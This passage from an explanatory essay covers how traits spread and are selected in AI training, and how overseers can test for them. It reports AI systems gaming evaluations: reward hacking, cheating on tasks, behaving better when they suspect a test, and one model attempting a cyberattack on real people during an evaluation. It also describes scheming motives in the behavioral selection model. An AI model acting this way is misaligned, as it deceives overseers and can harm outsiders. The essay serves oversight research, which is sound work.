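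The effect also depended on the system prompt. Before fine-tuning, one student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. Afterward, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when given the same system prompt as in fine-tuning, but in only 12.9% when given none. An overseer who tested the student without that prompt could easily have concluded that fine-tuning had no effect.

These limits don't make filtering safe. Cloud and colleagues got reliable transfer through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains its models. Even if a developer removes every example containing "goblin", other examples from the same model could in principle still pass on the habit, although nobody has shown this for goblins. A developer can reduce the risk by recording which model wrote each example. An overseer can also fine-tune a test copy on the filtered data and check it for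 the trait, both with the system prompts used in training and with others.

Filtering training data by comparing models' predictions may prevent the transfer of a trait even when filtering by the text's content fails. Nief and colleagues recount that other researchers traced the transfer to the few tokens at which the teacher and student would make different predictions. Leaving those tokens out of the training loss eliminated the transfer.

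### Attributing behaviour to training examples

The surest way to find out whether an example contributed to a trait is to retrain the model without it. Doing this for each of a million examples is impractical, so researchers estimate the effect instead. One approach uses the same product of gradients that describes spread, but traces a response back to the training examples. The overseer calculates **g**′ for the unwanted response and **g** for each training example, then ranks the examples by **g** · **g**′. The highest-ranked examples should have done the most to make the response more probable.

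Each gradient contains one number for each of the model's parameters. For a model with 8 billion parameters, storing the gradients of a million examples at two bytes per number would take 16 petabytes. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) says this is why existing methods struggle with large models, and proposes using gradients of the model's internal representations instead of its parameters.

Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated the features behind emergent misalignment. The top documents had recurring themes, such as villains and domination. To test whether these documents could be a source of the misalignment, the researchers fine-tuned models on them. The documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but question-and-answer pairs that a language model generated from the same material did.

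The form of the text therefore matters as well as its subject, though either the question-and-answer format or the model's phrasing could be responsible. Zhang and colleagues' chemistry data suggest that the format matters, because those answers caused misalignment even though people wrote them. The companies behind the four models have not disclosed their pretraining data, so Vetter and colleagues searched an open collection instead. They could find the kind of document that activates a feature, but could not identify the documents that created it.

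No single figure describes how accurate attribution is, because for most traits nobody knows which examples were responsible. Follow-up experiments have been discouraging. Bhalla and colleagues, for instance, mostly failed to suppress behaviours they had traced to preference data.

Detecting that a dataset contains a problem is easier than finding the examples responsible. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers in different proportions. Misalignment appeared in their tests when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad, but the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active at 5%. An overseer who monitors such a feature may get a warning while the model still behaves well. To find the cause, the overseer can divide the dataset into parts, fine-tune a copy of the model on each, and see which parts make the feature more active.

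## Testing whether a trait was selected or came along

An overseer who has traced a trait to a reward signal may still not know whether the signal favoured the trait itself or something that usually comes with it. At OpenAI, for example, responses that mentioned goblins may have scored well only because they were more playful in general. The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober named these two possibilities in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) and explained them using one of his son's toys.

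### Sober's sorting toy

The toy is a closed cylinder with plastic discs stacked inside it. Each disc has smaller holes than the one above. Balls of several sizes start at the top, and when a child shakes the cylinder, only the smallest fall all the way to the bottom. Balls of the same size also have the same colour, and the smallest happen to be green. They reach the bottom because of their size, not their colour. Sober would say there is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small ones.

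*Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) defines selection of a trait and selection for a trait. There is selection of a trait if individuals with it are fitter on average than individuals without it. There is selection for a trait if having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better. In training, reward takes the place of survival and reproduction.

Someone who only watches where the balls land can't tell whether size or colour matters, however long they watch. The regression that separates direct from indirect selection fails too. Let *z*₁ be 1 for a small ball and 0 for any other, and let *z*₂ be 1 for a green ball and 0 for any other. The small balls are the green balls, so *z*₁ always equals *z*₂, and the gradients (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) all make the same predictions. The formula **b** = **P**⁻¹**s** can't be used because the table **P** has no inverse.

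A few exceptions, such as a small red ball, make the problem solvable, but the estimates are imprecise if exceptions are rare. Suppose each of two traits appears in half of a model's responses, and a share *d* of responses have exactly one of them. The correlation between the traits is then 1 − 2*d*, and the variance of each estimated gradient is 1/(1 − (1 − 2*d*)²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. At *d* = 5%, an overseer needs about five times as many responses for the same precision, and at *d* = 1% about 25 times as many. Creating exceptions usually takes less work than collecting more ordinary responses.

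### Fodor's objection

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that "selection for" a trait made sense only where somebody does the selecting. In *Why Pigs Don't Have Wings* (London Review of Books, 2007), he wrote that breeders have minds, so there is a fact about which traits they breed for, and "if you want to know, just ask them". Natural selection has no mind. A white bear in the Arctic also matches its surroundings, and Fodor could not see how any theory of natural selection could determine whether polar bears were selected for being white or for matching their surroundings.

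He developed the argument with the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini, 2010). Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, reconstructs it roughly like this:

1. If there was selection for one of two traits that always occur together, and not for the other, then certain statements must be true about what would have happened if the traits had come apart.
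2. Such statements can be true only if selection has a mind, or if there are laws about which traits selection favours.
3. Natural selection has no mind, and there are no such laws.
4. So there was never selection for one of the two traits and not for the other.

Sober's main reply is that "selection for" describes a cause, and scientists routinely separate causes from correlations. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini agree that a person who gets drunk on whisky with ice can find out which ingredient is responsible by drinking each without the other. Sober says biologists can test hearts the same way. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. If animals did just as well when researchers muffled the noise, but died when researchers stopped the pumping, the researchers would know that the pumping mattered. Geneticists similarly test two genes that always occur together by disabling one, then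 the other, then both.

He also thinks there are general laws of the kind the argument rules out, although biologists call them models. One, from the statistician Ronald Fisher, is that a surplus of males produces selection for having daughters if the population mates at random and sons and daughters take the same resources to raise.

The philosophers Ned Block and Philip Kitcher gave a similar reply. They argued that if dark colour helps a moth survive, causation itself distinguishes the colour from whatever accompanies it, and no further mechanism is necessary. Simon Blackburn had similarly argued in the London Review of Books' *Letters* (2007) that two traits may occur together in nature while only one produces the advantage.

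In an update for the paperback edition, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini protested that they had never denied this, and called the view that Block and Kitcher attributed to them "preposterous". Scientists can find out which trait causes success, they wrote, but natural selection can't run experiments or question a builder. It depends only on the correlation between a trait and success, which is the same for two traits that always occur together. They also objected that if "selected for" just means "causes success", as Sober defines it, saying that a trait was selected for cannot explain why it succeeds.

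That last complaint has some force against the bare definition, but less against models like Fisher's, which specify the conditions for a trait to succeed. The rest of the dispute is largely about what a theory of evolution should explain, and an overseer doesn't need to settle it. Both sides accept that one trait can cause success while another only accompanies it, and that experiments can distinguish the two. Sober also agrees that if two traits always occur together, selection will increase both.

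### When the intention never reaches the reward

Asking the breeder is less reliable than Fodor suggests. In Darwin's unconscious selection, people change a breed through preferences they may not be aware of, so they could not give a full answer. Breeders' records can also be incomplete. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini say that floppy ears, curly tails and piebald coats obviously came along by accident as people bred animals for other purposes. But Canadian farmers had deliberately bred the ancestors of Belyaev's foxes, the best-known example, for white spotting decades earlier.

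The developers of a language model could honestly say which trait they wanted without identifying the one that caused the reward. Two companies could start from the same base policy and use the same prompts, reward and random seed. One wants correct answers and the other wants flattering ones, but in their data the correct answers are always the flattering ones, so both companies score each response identically and end up with identical models. What the developers want affects training only through the data and scores they supply. Their intent determines whether the selection was methodical or unconscious, but not which trait caused the reward.

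To find out whether a trait was selected or came along, an overseer has to examine the scorer. Fodor conceded, in a passage that Sober quotes, that the structure of the sorting toy determines what it sorts for, with no need for a mind. The same is true of a reward model or an automatic check. An overseer can test whether either one rewards flattery by giving it pairs of responses that differ only in flattery. This is the whisky-and-ice test, and it takes minutes because it requires no training.

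Even when the overseer knows what causes the reward, the model may have learned something else. In *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrates this problem with an animal that is rewarded for choosing a green triangle. The animal may be responding to the colour or to the shape, and only further experiments can show which.

### Separating the traits and retraining

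Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2022 with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program controlling the character earned its reward only by touching the coin. The program learned to play well. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the character often ran past it to the end of the level. In Sober's terms, there had been selection for reaching the coin, because that caused the reward. But the program had learned to run to the right, which worked just as well in every training level.

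When the researchers separated the two by putting the coin in a random place in even a small percentage of the training levels, the program made the mistake much less often.

They also tested a version of Harnad's question by training a program to find a yellow line in a maze, then offering it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually chose the gem, apparently because of a general preference for colour over shape. In 2023, Karolis Ramanauskas and Özgür Şimşek trained more than a thousand programs in a simplified version of the maze and found that the preference could change with the random seed alone, so it had been misleading to judge what the training favoured from a single program.

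To separate two traits in a language model, say correctness and flattery, an overseer needs answers with both traits, each trait alone, and neither. For each prompt, flattery should be equally common among the correct and the incorrect answers. If the developers train on fixed examples, they can rewrite or drop answers to achieve this balance. As in the earlier worked example, flattery should then stop growing if only correctness earns reward, but keep growing if raters also like flattery.

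This is harder to test in reinforcement learning because the model writes its own answers, and its flattering answers may keep being the correct ones. The developers can first fine-tune the base policy on a balanced set of examples. But this fine-tuning might reduce flattery by itself, so they also need a comparison run that starts from a policy fine-tuned on an unbalanced set of the same size. They then measure how much flattery grows from the starting point of each run. The test requires at least two fine-tuning runs and two reinforcement learning runs.

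Separating one trait from the others can fail without anyone noticing. If a language model rewrites the answers to remove flattery, it may also make them shorter or colder, and the retrained model may change because of those differences. Rao and colleagues showed how much a difference in length alone can distort the results of retraining. An overseer should compare the two sets of answers on every trait that is easy to measure before retraining the model.

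### Retraining from several seeds

If the trait arose by chance, it should not return reliably when developers repeat the training with different random seeds. A seed is the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices, such as the order of the examples and which responses the model samples. Each new run keeps the same data and objective, much as the replicate lines of mice all had the same rule for choosing parents.

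In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google trained 50 copies of an image classifier with different random seeds. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on pixelated images. The researchers called this underspecification, because the training data and the test score did not determine which of several equally good solutions training would find.

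R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues got a more extreme result in the same year with BERT, an early language model from Google. They fine-tuned 100 copies to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They then tested the copies on pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor." The first sentence in such a pair doesn't imply the second, but some copies always said that it did, and accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

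Newer models also vary with the seed. In Golechha and colleagues' study of reward hacking, changing only the seed greatly changed how often a model framed a colleague. A developer who had done only the run with less framing would have underestimated how much of it the training could produce.

To distinguish selection from chance, the overseer also needs control runs trained on uninformative scores, which serve the same purpose as Garland's unselected lines of mice. A clear result requires at least three runs of each kind. If the reward has no effect on the trait, all three runs on the real reward will show more of it than all three control runs only one time in 20. With two runs of each kind, this would happen one time in six.

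A selected trait may not grow in every run, because the model has to produce it by chance before training can reinforce it. Suppose a trick appears in one of every 10,000 responses, and the model samples 20,000 responses before some other solution takes over. The chance that it never produces the trick is about e⁻², or 14%. An overseer who sees the trick in four runs out of five should check whether the model ever produced it in the fifth.

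Repeating training with new seeds also can't show whether the reward favoured the trait directly. If flattery accompanies correctness in the base policy, it will grow in every run even though it doesn't affect the score. And if developers repeat only the last stage of training, every run starts with the same accidents of pretraining. D'Amour and colleagues found that the pretraining seed affected how much copies of BERT relied on gender stereotypes. Few developers could afford to repeat a large model's pretraining just to check for such effects.

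### Removing one reward signal

When several signals contribute to the reward, developers can leave one out, train again and see whether the trait still grows. Lamparth and colleagues did this with their length penalty. OpenAI published no such comparison for GPT-4o's flattery or for the goblins, so its explanations of them are less certain.

Leaving out a signal also changes how strongly the others act. Many training programs divide the rewards by their standard deviation to keep the updates at a steady size. If two independent signals each have a standard deviation of 1, their sum has a standard deviation of about 1.41. Without the first signal, the program divides the second by 1 instead of 1.41, which makes it 41% stronger. The trait might then grow or shrink because the remaining signal is stronger. Developers can avoid this by keeping the suspected signal but shuffling its scores among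 the responses to each prompt. The spread of the rewards stays about the same, but the shuffled scores no longer depend on what the responses contain.

Two signals may also favour the same trait. If users' ratings and a reward model trained on earlier ratings both reward flattery, removing only one may leave enough pressure for flattery to grow, and the overseer could wrongly conclude that neither signal favours it. This is why geneticists disable two linked genes together as well as separately. Testing all 32 combinations of five signals would take 96 runs at three seeds each. Removing one signal at a time takes only 18 runs, including the runs with all five signals, so it makes sense to start there and test pairs only if no single removal has an effect.

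### Asking for the unwanted trait

Inoculation prompting is a way to train a model on examples that contain two traits so that it learns only one of them. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits and kept them in ordinary conversations. The researchers then repeated the training on the same examples, but put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each one. When they tested this model without the instruction, it answered in English and still often used capitals. Training with an instruction to use capitals instead produced a model that spoke Spanish with almost no capitals.

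The method also worked when the two traits never appeared in the same answer. After training on equal numbers of Spanish and French answers, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When the researchers added the Spanish instruction only to the Spanish examples, the model reliably answered in French.

Their explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the model less. Suppose the model chooses only between English and Spanish, and gives Spanish a probability *p*. With the loss −log *p*, each Spanish example pushes the log-odds of Spanish upward in proportion to 1 − *p*. Without the instruction, *p* might be 0.01, which gives a push of 0.99. If the instruction raises *p* to 0.98, the push is only 0.02, about 50 times weaker. The instruction doesn't make the model more likely to use capitals, so the push toward capitals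 is as strong as before.

Tan and colleagues tested this explanation on a Qwen model. They first taught it to write in capitals when told it was Alice and in Spanish when told it was Bob. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after the model had learned them. The prompt therefore has to bring out the trait.

They also applied the method to emergent misalignment, training models on insecure code, on examples of reward hacking, and on answers expressing unusual tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. All three datasets caused some broad misalignment. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced it in every case, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. For insecure code, a prompt describing the subtle errors also reduced the misalignment, but a very similar prompt that did not mention the errors had no such effect.

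Inoculation is less useful for diagnosis than the other experiments. If the Spanish disappears and the capitals remain, the overseer knows that the model can learn one without the other. But the overseer still can't tell whether raters preferred the Spanish or only tolerated it for the sake of the capitals, because the instruction would suppress it in either case. Inoculation is more useful as a remedy, and an easy one, since it needs no new answers and only one new training run.

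In GPT-4.1, though not in Qwen, the Spanish instruction had the side effect of weakening the learning of capitals. Inoculation also doesn't fully remove a trait. Models inoculated against the effects of insecure code still became broadly misaligned when a test prompt included "You write insecure code", a prompt that wasn't used in their training. An overseer should test an inoculated model with both neutral prompts and prompts that hint at the unwanted trait.

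### Matching results to the five routes

The experiments give different patterns of results depending on how the trait arose. The table splits the fifth route into its two parts because an accident of training and an inherited trait behave differently when developers train again.

| How the trait arose | Scoring edited pairs | Separating the traits and retraining | Retraining with new seeds | Removing the suspected signal |
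|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Evaluators prefer it | They favour the version with the trait | Still grows | Grows in nearly every run | Stops growing |
| 2. It varies with something they prefer | They are indifferent | Stops growing | Grows in nearly every run | Stops growing if the signal rewarded the other trait |
| 3. The training environment favours it | The automatic check passes it, but people reject it | Still grows | Grows in the runs that discover it | Stops growing once developers close the loophole |
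| 4. Shared parameters spread it from another task | Tells little, because the scored responses don't show the trait | Does not apply | Usually appears, in very different amounts | Stops growing if the other task's reward was responsible |
| 5a. Chance | They are indifferent | Unpredictable | Appears in some runs, including control runs | Unpredictable |
| 5b. The base policy had it | Could go either way | Little change | Present in every run, including control runs | Little change |

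Few real traits will match a single row. For instance, if separating flattery from correctness halves the growth of flattery, the first two routes probably both contributed. The experiments also vary greatly in cost, so a sensible overseer would sample the base policy first, then score edited pairs, and retrain only if the answer would change what the developers do.

### The same behaviour from different motives

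These experiments can show why a behaviour grew in training, but a model may behave the same way for several different reasons. In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research proposed the behavioral selection model as a way to think about this.

The basic unit of Mallen and Shlegeris's model is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside the AI that influences what it does, such as one that makes a robot reach for rubbish when it sees some. Training selects a pattern when it makes the pattern more influential. In principle, researchers could measure this influence by removing the pattern and calculating the KL divergence between the AI's action probabilities with and without it. A motive is a pattern that favours whichever actions the AI expects to lead to a particular result. Mallen and Shlegeris use the word to predict behaviour and don't claim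 that a motive is a distinct part of the network.

To predict which motives will gain influence, they draw a diagram of causes and effects. In their example, a coding agent earns reward for passing tests and for pleasing a reward model. Its actions affect the reward, the reward affects which patterns still have influence after release, and that influence affects what happens in the world later. Three kinds of motive do as well as possible in this diagram:

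- A **fitness-seeker** wants the reward itself, or wants to have influence after release.
- A **schemer** wants something that such influence would make possible, such as long-term power, and earns reward as a means to it.
- A **kludge** is a mixture of narrower motives that together earn high reward, such as wanting to pass every test and wanting to please whoever is reading.

All three would pass the tests, including incorrect ones. A model whose only motive was to write correct code would fail the incorrect tests and lose reward. So if the reward is flawed, the motive the developers intended is at a disadvantage.

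The formula for reweighting responses gives a rough idea of how large this disadvantage is. If motives A and B competed as responses do, training would change the odds between them like this:

odds of A after training = odds of A before training × e^(λ(*r*_A − *r*_B))

When both motives earn the same reward, the exponential is 1 and the odds don't change, however strong the selection pressure. Suppose instead that A is the intended motive, starts 20 times as likely as B, and earns 0.1 points less. At λ = 10, A is still about seven times as likely as B, but at λ = 50, B is about seven times as likely. This is only an illustration, because one model can have several motives at once, and they don't compete as separately as responses do.

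Mallen and Shlegeris compare their model to Bayesian inference, in which both the prior odds and the evidence count. They expect real systems to fall short of the maximum reward, partly because many tricks that would increase reward never come up in training, so the tendencies a model has before selection matter a great deal. They say that pretraining favours motives that are common in human writing, and that a general motive such as seeking reward may need fewer parameters than a long list of special rules. Schemers might be likely because many different long-term goals would lead to scheming, or unlikely because it takes extra reasoning to work out that reward serves a distant goal.

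Critics of the proposal have focused on these prior tendencies. One objected that the number of possible scheming goals proves nothing unless someone shows that neural networks are about equally likely to learn each of them. This seems right, since trained models write English even though there are vastly more ways to write nonsense. Another argued that the first dangerous systems will be far from optimal, so research on prior tendencies would be more useful than further analysis of which motives get the most reward. The same critic pointed out that developers also shape motives with written descriptions of the character they want, a method that has little to do with reward. Mallen replied that the proposed model can include any process that makes some patterns more influential, not only reward, and agreed that more experiments on prior tendencies would be welcome.

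In a later clarification, Mallen explained why motives matter even when they produce the same behaviour in training. If a model cheats on programming tests because it wants reward, a more capable version might look for new ways to get reward, such as manipulating the people who provide it. If it cheats because of a few narrow habits, a more capable version is less likely to invent such a strategy. An overseer who has measured only how often each model cheats can't tell these cases apart.

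As with the coin and the end of the level, researchers can distinguish motives by finding a situation where the motives lead to different actions. Mallen and Shlegeris describe one in which developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A model that wants reward should accept, even if it expects the developers to train the tendency away afterwards, while one that wants influence after release should refuse so that it doesn't look bad. But a model with the motives its developers intended would also refuse, so this test can expose a reward-seeker but can't show that a model that refuses is safe.

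The most serious objection is that something other than selection may finally determine a model's motives. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, liked the proposal but said it left out the possibility that a capable AI may reflect on its own motives and revise them. In the clarification, Mallen agreed that this was a major omission and that reflection might even be the main cause of AI motives. Mallen also expects AI systems to influence one another through shared memory and communication, much as human culture shapes what people want. If so, a model's motives could change after release without further training, and an overseer would have to keep testing them while the model is in use.

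## Keeping the tests from becoming selection criteria

Farmers can pull up only the weeds they recognise. The plants they miss set seed, so over generations the weeds come to resemble the crop. Biologists call this crop mimicry, or Vavilovian mimicry after the Russian botanist Nikolai Vavilov, who used it to explain the origin of rye. In his account, rye began as a weed in wheat fields. Farmers pulled up the plants that looked least like wheat and sifted out the seeds that differed most from wheat grains. Over generations, the surviving rye became so similar to wheat that people could harvest it too. Because rye tolerates cold and poor soil better than wheat, they eventually grew it as a crop in its own right.

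Ye, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Genomic evidence of human selection on Vavilovian mimicry*, studied barnyard grass, a weed of rice paddies, from the Yangtze basin. Only some populations there mimic rice. The researchers measured plants of both kinds and sequenced their genomes. The mimics' tillers (shoots from the base of a grass) grow at a smaller angle, so the seedlings look like young rice. The mimics evolved from the ordinary form as recently as 1,000 years ago. The parts of the genome that showed signs of selection contained 87 genes that probably affect the plant's shape, including LAZY1, a key gene for tiller angle.

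The mimics had also passed through a genetic bottleneck, but drift alone is unlikely to make a weed look like the crop around it. We also can't tell from the genomes whether farmers selected the mimics by eye, since an upright plant may compete better for light among closely planted rice. Weeding is still a likely cause. Kenneth Olsen, one of the researchers, points out in WashU's *Hiding in plain sight* that Asian rice farmers have traditionally weeded by hand and easily spot any weed that sticks out.

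This differs slightly from unconscious selection in Darwin's sense, because the farmers did not value the plants they left behind. Similarly, a developer who discards every checkpoint that fails a test for flattery keeps candid ones, but also any that flatter in ways the test doesn't cover. The test becomes a selection criterion if its result influences which model the developer keeps, whether the developer meant it for research, for safety or for choosing a model.

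A different test selects for different traits. Looking like rice doesn't protect a weed from herbicide, so farmers who spray select for resistance instead. *Genomic insights into the evolution of Echinochloa species*, which covers 737 samples of barnyard grasses and millets from 16 countries, reports several mutations that make the weeds resistant to herbicides.

### The best of ten

Suppose developers have ten versions of a model and no reason to expect any of them to be more candid than the others. They give all ten a test of candour and keep the one with the highest score. Each score has two parts:

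score = true candour + luck

Luck includes the choice of questions, the random sampling of responses and the judges' mistakes. Suppose luck and real differences are independent, follow bell curves and contribute equally to the variance of the scores. The highest of ten scores is then about 1.54 standard deviations above average. Since half the variance is real, on average half the winner's lead, or 0.77 standard deviations, is real too. This is the breeder's equation with the real share of the variance in place of heritability.

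The developers were right to choose the top scorer, because a version picked at random would have had no expected advantage. But they would be wrong to report 1.54 as an estimate of how candid it is. The overestimate grows with the number of candidates. The best of 100 scores about 2.51 standard deviations above average, of which 1.25 is luck.

Reusing a test makes the overestimate worse. Say the developers make ten variants of the winner, keep the best, and continue in this way for five rounds. If the questions stay the same, a version that happens to suit them will pass this on to its variants. For simplicity, suppose that all of the luck is of this kind and that the variants differ as much in every round:

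| | Winner's score | True advantage | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Five rounds, same questions | 7.69 | 3.85 | 3.85 |
| Five rounds, new questions each time | 4.62 | 3.85 | 0.77 |

The model improves equally in both five-round cases, so reusing the questions doesn't harm the model here, but it does make the score a poor measure of it. Real overestimates would be smaller, because some of the luck comes from sampling and disappears when the developers rerun the test.

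Training directly on test questions causes a similar problem, and the same protection applies. In a correction to its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained the model on both the public training questions and the public test questions of ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles. The reported scores were still informative because they came from a semi-private set that Anthropic had not trained on.

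New questions remove the effect of luck, but they don't help if the rest of the variance comes from a lasting trait, such as recognising tests and behaving better in them. The winner would then score about 1.54 on a new test of the same kind, and half of its lead would still have nothing to do with candour. A rice farmer who checked the same seedlings by eye a second time would have the same problem.

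### How often models suspect a test

Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96% of runs of one test the model considered whether it was being evaluated, regardless of what it concluded.

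Anthropic used a narrower measure in its November 2026 assessment of Mythos 5.2, which *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes. An investigator used interpretability tools to examine the model's internals during automated audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

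cheema objects that Anthropic reported neither the direction nor the size of the effect on behaviour. This is a fair complaint, because a model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or might do something harmful on the assumption that nobody real will suffer.

There is some evidence of the first effect in Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but stricter safeguards. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task that deliberately offers a chance to cheat. Adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour reduced cheating from 34% to 7% of runs. For Fable 5.1, the same line reduced it only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and chose the line because it had seemed the most telling in earlier tests. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that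 happened to have loopholes, so an overseer who used only the deliberate traps would have overestimated its honesty.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, reports a gap in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for substantially raised its success rate if the description was correct and lowered it if the description was wrong. The two studies may be compatible, since the line that peralice added also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

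Bad behaviour still counts as evidence when a model says it suspects a test. In July 2026, during an AISI evaluation, Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of the test.

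### Where test awareness comes from

Training may have selected for the ability to recognise tests. Many reinforcement learning tasks resemble tests, and a model that works out how the automatic check or reward model scores responses will often earn more reward. Developers may add to the effect by keeping the checkpoints that do best in safety tests, since some checkpoints may do well because they recognise the tests. This second effect is probably smaller, because developers compare relatively few checkpoints, while a training run scores an enormous number of responses.

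General ability could also explain the rise in awareness, since a more capable model should more easily notice an implausible company or a password left in plain view. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, judged Mythos 5.2 substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, so awareness and ability rose together. Or models may have learned about tests from the papers, company reports and forum posts that describe them, which make up a growing part of the text available for training.

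The rise in test awareness among Chinese models does little to decide between these explanations. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that these models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, attributes the finding to Neo Research and says it covered models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. One company's choice of tests is unlikely to explain a rise at several companies, but reinforcement learning, greater ability and newer training text all could.

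An apparent rise in test awareness may also come partly from a change in wording. *Evaluation Awareness* reports Anthropic's finding that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, commented on being in a test about 30% more often than Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed this mainly to the model refusing more often and phrasing its refusals differently, not to a large change in how it reasoned about tests.

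Comparisons between released models can't separate the explanations, because the models differ in training, ability and data all at once. More controlled comparisons could:

| Comparison | If training selected for awareness | If it comes from general ability | If it comes from text about tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on real scores and on uninformative scores | Grows more with real scores, even among equally able checkpoints | Grows only as far as ability does | Similar in both |
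| Published tests and equally artificial new ones | Similar on both | Similar on both | Higher on the published tests |
| Small models pretrained with and without text about tests | Little difference | Little difference | Lower without the text |
| Checkpoints that developers kept and equally able ones they rejected | Higher in those they kept, if their choices contributed | Similar | Similar |

These comparisons need a measure of awareness that doesn't depend on what the model says, especially for a base policy that hasn't learned to reason aloud. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all the models tested distinguish evaluation from deployment in at least some of their layers. An overseer could track this difference across training stages.

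Penalising the signs of test awareness that a monitor sees can teach a model to hide that awareness.

### Safeguards and their costs

Developers can set some tests aside and never use them to choose between models. They can first check that these tests detect a trait deliberately planted in a model. Nobody then looks at the finished models' results until the choice is final. The drawback is that these tests can't help anyone improve a model during development. If one of them reveals something dangerous, the developers should act on it, because ignoring it would be irresponsible. But acting on the result makes the test a selection criterion, so they should then stop treating that test as independent evidence.

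Developers can extend their inventory of choices that select for traits by logging every decision that a test informed. Each entry should list the versions compared, their scores and the one chosen. Keeping the log takes staff time, and it will be incomplete if people don't record casual glances at the results.

With such a log, an overseer can also correct a winner's score. If the developers give each candidate two equivalent tests with different questions, the correlation between the scores estimates the share of the variance that reflects real differences between candidates. If the correlation is 0.5, the overseer should halve the winner's lead. With only ten candidates, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation would run from about −0.2 to 0.9, so it is better to combine data from many decisions.

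After each decision, the developers need fresh questions for the next one. They could write 5,000 questions and open 500 at a time, enough for ten decisions, but each result would be less precise. If a model flatters in 5% of its answers, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points with all 5,000 questions and 1 point with 500. New questions may also be harder or easier than the old ones, so developers should also give each new set to a saved older model. If the same people write every set in the same style, a model that recognises the style will recognise the new questions too.

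A separate team can keep the questions away from the people who train the model, but it needs time and access. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1 and ran a few evaluations. Its assessment of the model's ability to do AI research relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR worked under an unpaid agreement and wrote the first draft, which Anthropic could review and edit. A separate team may also be unable to reach a conclusion. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model talked so often about being tested.

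Even when an outside team runs it, a test becomes a selection criterion if developers revise the model until the team approves it. The team can limit this by reporting only whether the model passed, but then the developers learn less about what to fix.

Observing real use avoids the problem of artificial test scenarios, and Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI has started to directly track the gap between tests and real use. But observing real use can intrude on users' privacy, and harm may occur before anyone notices. Rare behaviour also takes a lot of data to find. If a model does something once in 100,000 conversations, an overseer has to check about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

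Records of real use can also become selection criteria, as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did for GPT-4o. If developers choose a model because it did well with users in March, they need conversations from after that choice to find out how good it is.
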